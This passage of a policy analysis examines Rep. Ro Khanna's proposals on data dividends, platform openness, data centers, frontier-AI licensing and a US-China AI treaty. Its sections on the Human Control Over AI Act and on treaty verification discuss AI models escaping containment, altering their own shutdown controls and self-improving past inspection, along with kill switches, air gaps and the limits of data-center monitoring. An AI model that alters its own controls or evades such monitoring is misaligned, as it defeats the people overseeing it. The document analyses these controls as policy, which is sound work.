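The labor and tax proposals are now central to Khanna's program, but the 2018 list contains nothing about jobs, wages or taxes. He was already calling for the workforce agency in September 2025, according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI*. In December 2026 he told an unofficial hearing on AI and China that Congress must regulate and tax AI to protect jobs, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

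Two proposals, the data dividend and the opening of platforms, take up subjects from 2018, but Khanna does not make the connection himself. Neither the Fox News article nor his longer April version, *AI for the People* (2026), mentions the Internet Bill of Rights.

### A payment is not a right to refuse

The data dividend would be a yearly check to every American for the data they generate, whether businesses use it or governments do, for purposes such as public health and traffic management. Khanna gives no amount or formula. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already suggested a data dividend in 2019. The Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works* lists the questions Newsom's suggestion left open, including how to value data and divide the proceeds.

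Like the 2018 list, the dividend assumes that companies owe something to the people whose data they use, but it gives those people a different kind of claim. Opt-in consent prevents a company from using a person's data unless she agrees. With a dividend, the company can use the data without her consent, and she is paid afterward at a price someone else has set. Legal scholars call the first a property rule and the second a liability rule. The job applicant would receive a payment, but her résumé would stay in the training data and the model would still reject her.

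Congress could adopt both the check and data minimization. But if the check grew with the amount of data companies used, voters would have a reason to want more data collection, which data minimization aims to reduce.

The main objection is that one person's data is worth little. On Marketplace (2019), a guest discussing Newsom's idea said that people might be shocked by how little their data would sell for, because companies make their money by combining it with a lot of other data. As a hypothetical example, if companies earned $300 billion a year from Americans' data and Congress took 5% of it, the fund would receive $15 billion, or about $44 for each of 340 million people. Sending each person $1,000 would require $340 billion, more than the companies earned.

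The net gain might be less than $44. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that data dividends amount to a new tax whose cost falls on consumers. If companies in the example passed half of that cost on through higher prices, the average person would be $22 better off.

Some supporters would charge AI companies without pricing each person's data. Schneier on Security's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* proposes that companies pay a tiny fee for each word or pixel their AI systems produce. The fees would go into a fund that pays everyone, much as Alaska shares its oil money with residents. Vincent (2026), who worked on a 2021 report about data dividends, would tax more capable systems more, on the presumption that they rely more heavily on shared data. A company could avoid the tax by showing which data its system's abilities came from.

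These versions answer the objection fairly well because they treat the data as a common resource, so no one needs to know what each person contributed. But an equal payment to everyone from a tax on AI companies no longer depends much on personal data. The Marketplace guest similarly said that society can already use taxes to recover value from companies that profit at its expense. Khanna put the dividend in his principle on taxes, which suits it better than a list of privacy rights would.

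### Opening the platforms

Khanna's call to "require platforms to open up so Americans can connect freely across them" comes more clearly from the 2018 rights. Those included data portability, and his 2022 book added interoperability. Email already works this way, since someone with a Gmail address can write to someone who uses Outlook. In 2018 Khanna wanted people to be able to take their data elsewhere, but in 2026 he presents openness as a protection against algorithms that spread hate to keep people engaged, presumably because users who can leave without losing touch with their friends have more power over a platform.

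Openness could also work against that aim. A platform that must accept messages from other services will receive some from services with looser rules, so hateful posts could spread more easily. The platform would need the right to filter incoming messages, and regulators would have to distinguish honest filtering from filtering meant to shut out competitors.

Khanna has proposed two changes to Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, and the narrower one is easier to combine with openness. In the Fox News article he wanted to end the shield for violent content that platforms amplify. In *AI for the People* he went much further, writing that "we should eliminate Section 230" in order to regulate such content. A platform liable for everything it carries would have good reason to refuse posts from outsiders.

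None of this would help the job applicant, and Khanna does not extend the idea to AI assistants. A person who has used one chatbot for years might want to move their conversation history to a competitor. The 2018 wording, about moving all personal data from one network to the next, comes closer to covering that than the sixth principle of 2026.

### The Data Center Bill of Rights

Khanna developed the fifth principle, on data centers, into a second "bill of rights". He formally introduced it on 3 August (U.S. House of Representatives, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that every American*, 2026), and his office announced it on 6 August (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights*, 2026). It is a simple resolution, which states the opinion of one chamber. TechRadar's *A step too far?* notes that it would not go to the Senate or the president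 and has no legal force. Even if the House adopted it, Congress would have to pass a law to create the rights.

Like the 2018 list, it has ten items. Four concern the power to refuse:

- to keep data centers out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet away from any home, school, hospital, nursing home or childcare facility
- to reject any proposed data center through a transparent community process
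- to keep counties and municipalities free to prohibit or regulate data centers without the state overruling them
- to adopt statewide pauses until the state protects electricity bills and water supplies and gives communities a real say

The other six set conditions for building data centers. Electricity rates for households and small businesses must not rise. The centers must use clean energy and stay within strict limits on noise and air pollution. Communities would get an independent impact report before approval, enforceable agreements on local benefits, and regular reports on water use. Owners would have to pay their fair share of state and local taxes, and any subsidy would come with terms that let the public take the money back.

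The 2,500-foot distance comes from a dispute over natural gas. Khanna told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights' took lessons from Philly*, 2026) that he learned of it on a tour of 15 Pennsylvania counties, where people wanted gas wells kept that far from homes. A state grand jury had recommended the figure in 2020. Khanna acknowledged that data centers do not pose the same hazards as gas wells, so the figure has no independent basis for data centers. A single house would rule out data centers on about 450 acres around it. TechRadar objects that the rule would exclude much of urban and some of suburban America and push data centers into rural areas.

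The 2018 rights mostly belong to individuals, who each decide about their own data. The resolution refers to "every American and community", but one person cannot ban a data center or negotiate a benefits agreement. The community makes those decisions, which also bind residents who wanted to sell the land or work on the construction site. A collective decision suits data centers because everyone nearby shares the same water supply and hears the same noise, whereas one person can refuse to share data even if a neighbor agrees to.

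The protection for local decisions would stop a state from overruling a county that refuses a data center, but a statewide pause could still overrule a county that wants one.

The resolution does not mention personal data. Khanna had linked data centers to personal data in May, when he called them "a data extraction project" in an interview for Angelo (2026), *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*. Angelo pointed out that data centers don't exactly extract personal data, though companies that rent space in them face lawsuits over how they handle it. The resolution keeps the name and ten-item form of the 2018 Internet Bill of Rights but hardly any of its content.

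It also reflects a change in Khanna's position. At the Stanford event, Sanders repeated his call for a national moratorium on new data centers. Khanna did not want one and preferred to "steer" AI, according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*. He pointed to Singapore, which emphasizes renewable energy and water efficiency. Sanders introduced his moratorium bill in the Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version. Khanna again said no when asked about their proposal in April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI* (2026).

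After the tour he called for a pause in Pennsylvania until the state adopts protections and local controls, telling the Inquirer he was "surprised by the anger" there. Giving states the right to pause does not contradict his opposition to a national pause, since each state would choose for itself. But in February he had proposed conditions for building data centers, and by August he also supported a halt in at least one state. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, describes his resolution and Ocasio-Cortez's bill as seemingly competing visions from two possible presidential candidates, at a time when 71% of Americans oppose building data centers in their area. Khanna's change of position fits those political circumstances, though he told the Inquirer that some of his Silicon Valley constituents would not like it.

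## How does Khanna propose to control the most advanced AI models?

Khanna wants companies to get federal permission before they train or release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. He also wants to ban AI systems from improving themselves until the government has safeguards in place. Two years earlier, he had asked California's governor to veto a state bill that required much less.

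### Khanna's opposition to SB 1047

In January 2024, Patel (2024) asked Khanna about AI, privacy and social media in *Rep. Ro Khanna on what it will take for Congress to regulate*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. Khanna said the United States needed to regain its leadership in regulating technology, according to Best of AI's *Rep. Ro Khanna on regulating Big Tech, banning TikTok* (2024). That summer he had to take a position on a specific proposal.

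California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to disclose how they prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and they would have been liable for catastrophes (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). The bill did not require a license. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that companies would not need an agency's permission.

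In a statement on the bill, reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Khanna agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation, but he thought this bill would be ineffective, punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, and hurt innovation. He wanted to start with labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust provisions. The privacy rules continued his 2018 work, but none of the three measures would require a company to check whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

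On 15 August, Khanna and seven other House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as deepfakes. They also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

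Wiener had agreed to narrow the bill, partly at the suggestion of the AI company Anthropic. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that he dropped the threat of perjury charges against developers whose safety certifications turned out to be wrong. He also limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which the Office of Sen. Wiener says turns leading companies' voluntary safety practices into law.

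### State laws and a federal agency

Khanna has been more consistent about federal preemption of state laws. He was not "a big fan" of a bipartisan privacy bill, evidently the 2022 one, because it would have displaced California's law. In an interview that his office reposted, he said that "California should be the floor" and that federal law should be stronger.

In September 2025 Khanna told Axios that the problem was a complete lack of AI regulation, not an excess of it. That December he argued that states must serve as policy laboratories because Congress was unlikely to pass a meaningful AI law, according to TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025). He cited the debate over SB 1047 as an example, although he had asked Newsom to veto that bill. The two positions are compatible, since Khanna can think a law unwise and still believe a state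 has the right to pass it. But he and other opponents of SB 1047 had also pointed to Congress's work on AI, and by the end of 2025 he expected little from Congress.

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that same month. According to Khanna's *AI for the People*, the order authorizes the Justice Department to sue states and directs regulators to withhold broadband money from states that keep their AI laws. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) had already called earlier proposals of that kind "deeply misguided". Khanna expected states to win some of the court battles but wrote that Democrats also needed their own alternative.

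In December 2025 Khanna's federal proposals were still modest. He wanted to end the tax advantage of machines over workers, crack down on AI bots that degrade public debate, and protect minors on social platforms. By April 2026, when he published *AI for the People*, he was also calling for compulsory outside verification of advanced models and a federal agency to regulate them. He contrasted this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office whose work with companies is voluntary, and cited nuclear energy and aviation as examples to follow. Both comparisons imply advance approval, because regulators license reactors before they run and certify airliners before they carry passengers.

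Khanna defended the idea in June in an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Catching Up With Ro Khanna* (2026). He said that technology leaders themselves call AI the most important technology since fire, and that the country already has agencies for electricity and nuclear power.

### The Human Control Over AI Act

CNBC's Garrett Downs reported on 28 September 2026 that Khanna planned a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act and had shared a summary with CNBC. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes that report in detail but had not seen the bill. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also described the bill as forthcoming. As of early December, only the summary appears to be public, with no text or bill number, so the exact definitions are unknown.

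The bill would ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors and each improvement helps to make the next. The danger is that the system could change faster than people can check it. The ban would also cover models that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, since such a model could remove the means of correcting it. A company could go ahead only after the government had put safeguards in place and a new federal agency had approved the activity.

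Other work on frontier models could continue under the agency's supervision. In roughly the order in which a company would meet them, the requirements are:

1. **Training.** The company needs a license. The agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would also regulate the advanced chips they use.
2. **Auditing.** Independent auditors work inside the lab and report directly to the agency.
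3. **Testing.** The agency sets standards for closed test environments, for "air gaps" that cut computers off from outside networks, and for kill switches. Further controls are meant to keep models from escaping.
4. **Release.** The company needs a license to deploy the model, and extensive liability insurance.
5. **Violations.** Employees face criminal penalties if they disable safeguards, kill switches, activity logs or containment, and so does anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations becomes a crime against humanity.

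The bill also asks the administration to seek enforceable international agreements and to use targeted export controls to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI.

Placing auditors inside the labs matters because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it. Inspectors who saw only finished products could miss self-improvement.

The ban's effect depends largely on what counts as a model improving itself. AI already has a role "in building the next generation of AI itself", as Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, put it in an announcement from the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If the ban covers only a model that retrains itself with no person involved, a lab could avoid it by having an engineer approve each step. A ban covering any model that writes code for its successor could stop routine work at every leading lab.

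That definition would matter less under a bill from Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal officials track self-improvement rather than prohibit it. Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down and to report incidents, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Khanna would ban one way of building AI, and only until the agency approves it. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want broader restrictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules.

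### Permission instead of consent

Khanna wrote the 2018 list, which gave individuals claims against companies, after talks with several of the largest companies. He says AI safety nonprofits shaped the new bill, rather than the wishes of AI executives. He named Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which measures what AI models can do on their own; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone; and Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems might evade human control. Stan does not say which provisions came from which group, or whether any of them endorses the bill.

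Some people in the AI industry are open to slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only that the government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, not that it require licenses.

Opt-in consent works when refusing protects the person who refuses. A Facebook user who won't let the company share her data gains some protection whatever her neighbors decide. But if an AI system escaped its developer's control and disabled power grids, the blackout would reach even people who had declined its terms of service and never used it. And if the law required everyone's agreement before a company could train a model, any one person could stop the project.

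Lawsuits after the event have a related weakness. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million, or 1% of the expected damage. That gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge for the risk in advance and might insist on precautions. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, and if a model caused human extinction, no one would be alive to bring a lawsuit.

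A license avoids these problems by letting a public agency decide for everyone before the danger arises, but the result then depends on who runs the agency. Khanna told Krugman he couldn't tell whether the Trump administration had taken an interest in controlling Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws, because it was concerned about safety or because it wanted to punish Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had quarreled with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over military uses of AI. An administration that wanted to punish a company could do far more damage by refusing it a license. Congress could give the agency some independence from the president, but Stan reports no such provision.

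### Objections to licensing and the ban

The most developed objections come from the debate over SB 1047, and Khanna made some of them himself. They apply more strongly to a bill that requires licenses.

One objection is that strict rules drive companies away. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who led the 2024 letter, cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. A national law would at least stop companies from avoiding the rules by moving to another state. Khanna's general answer, which he gave to Krugman, is that American companies should "compete with excellence" and export AI that meets the highest standards of safety and privacy. This is plausible for products whose buyers can judge safety and will pay for it. It is a weaker defense of the ban on self-improvement, which could hold back research whether or not customers value the result. In April, Khanna had written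 that the point of his program was "not to slow innovation", but the ban is meant to slow at least one kind.

A coalition letter posted by the technology trade group NetChoice objected that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse" (NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024)). Newsom's veto message similarly objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Khanna's reply can be inferred from a September 2026 television interview, in which he said AI poses two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Rules against misusing a model do not help if it slips out of its developer's control during training or testing, when it has no outside users. The coalition's objection is therefore reasonable for misuse but fails for loss of control, the risk that Khanna's ban addresses.

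The argument that the science is immature is stronger. Lofgren complained that SB 1047 made companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. A licensing agency would have the same difficulty, because without reliable tests it could not say what a safe model must pass. In 2024 Khanna and his colleagues treated the lack of good tests as a reason not to regulate, but his 2026 bill would keep the ban in force until there are safeguards. Which approach is better depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, and Khanna's estimate has clearly changed. He signed a letter that called existential risks hypothetical, and two years later told CNBC that "there's actually a civilizational extinction risk". The ban also has no reported end date, so it would become permanent if the agency never finished its standards.

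Licensing may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Mark Surman, president of the nonprofit software developer Mozilla, told Roll Call that SB 1047 would probably have shut out developers who build on open-source AI. He thought they could become liable for what others did with their work. Khanna's focus on four large labs would spare most small developers, but a fifth company trying to catch up would need lawyers, auditors and insurance before it could train a competing model. The four would already have income to pay for them. The reported summary contains nothing to offset this advantage, although Khanna had called for antitrust provisions in 2024.

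A list of four companies would also soon be out of date. The law would need a general threshold, and the obvious candidate is training cost. But as computing gets cheaper, more capable models would fall below a fixed cost threshold.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the auditors, since employees have little reason to report conduct that could send them to prison. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and others had argued that SB 1047 could be used to jail developers, and Wiener removed the perjury provision they cited. Khanna, who had worried about punishing individual entrepreneurs, now proposes criminal penalties for individual employees. His version is easier to defend in one respect, because it punishes people for disabling a safeguard or knowingly deploying an unauthorized system, but apparently not for making an honest mistake about a model's safety.

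### A treaty with China, and an American lead

Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2026 he wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, urging them to follow OpenAI and Anthropic in slowing AI development until society has guardrails. According to KYMA's *California congressman on potential AI misuse and AI Force* (2026), he said on CBS's Face the Nation that none had replied by 20 September.

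At an unofficial hearing in early December, he restated five principles for a treaty between the United States and China, which IANS reported:

- a global pause on recursive self-improvement
- a global pause on artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory auditing
- robust verification that China complies

The second principle would set a stricter rule for the world than his bill reportedly would for American labs, which could train toward such AI if the agency gave them a license.

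Kill switches would be hard to reconcile with China's practice of releasing models for anyone to download. A company can shut down its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers. Applied strictly, the principle would require China to stop releasing its strongest models openly.

Khanna proposed international monitoring and checks at data centers to tell whether a model is being trained or used. Such checks could expose a large secret training run. They would be less effective against self-improvement, because a model that designs experiments and writes code for its successor is being used, not trained, and from outside that work may look like any other programming.

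Khanna does not expect a comprehensive treaty while Trump is president, so he called for quick action in three areas, beginning with AI-driven cyberattacks. He said American models generally have better safeguards against being used for such attacks than China's downloadable models do, and that a collapse of critical infrastructure would hurt China just as much. That shared interest makes a narrow agreement on cyberattacks more realistic than a pause.

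At the same hearing, he argued that the United States must stay ahead. He said that it cannot regulate or tax AI if Chinese models become the world's default, and that a Chinese victory would spread the surveillance state. In September he had said that "winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war". He calls his combined position "competing with common sense".

The two aims are partly compatible. A country can limit the most dangerous research and still compete on chips, products and reliability, and the side that is ahead has more to offer in a negotiation. But Khanna's bill would ban self-improvement in the United States immediately, while it only asks the administration to seek agreements with other countries. If self-improvement is as powerful as he fears, Chinese labs that continued it could take the lead he considers essential.

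His best answer is that Chinese companies depend on American ones. He told CBS that they copy American models through "distillation" (training a model on another model's answers), and that some American safeguards would therefore protect the world. That is doubtful for most of the safeguards in his bill, such as auditors and kill switches, because distillation doesn't copy them. But if Chinese progress relies on copying, slower American progress would slow China too, at least until its labs learned to advance without copying. Export controls on chips could prolong the delay.

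China also has to want the treaty. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. A pause that froze both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead, so it would give China the least reason to sign. China could more easily accept a common ceiling, but the American lead would last only until Chinese labs reached that ceiling.
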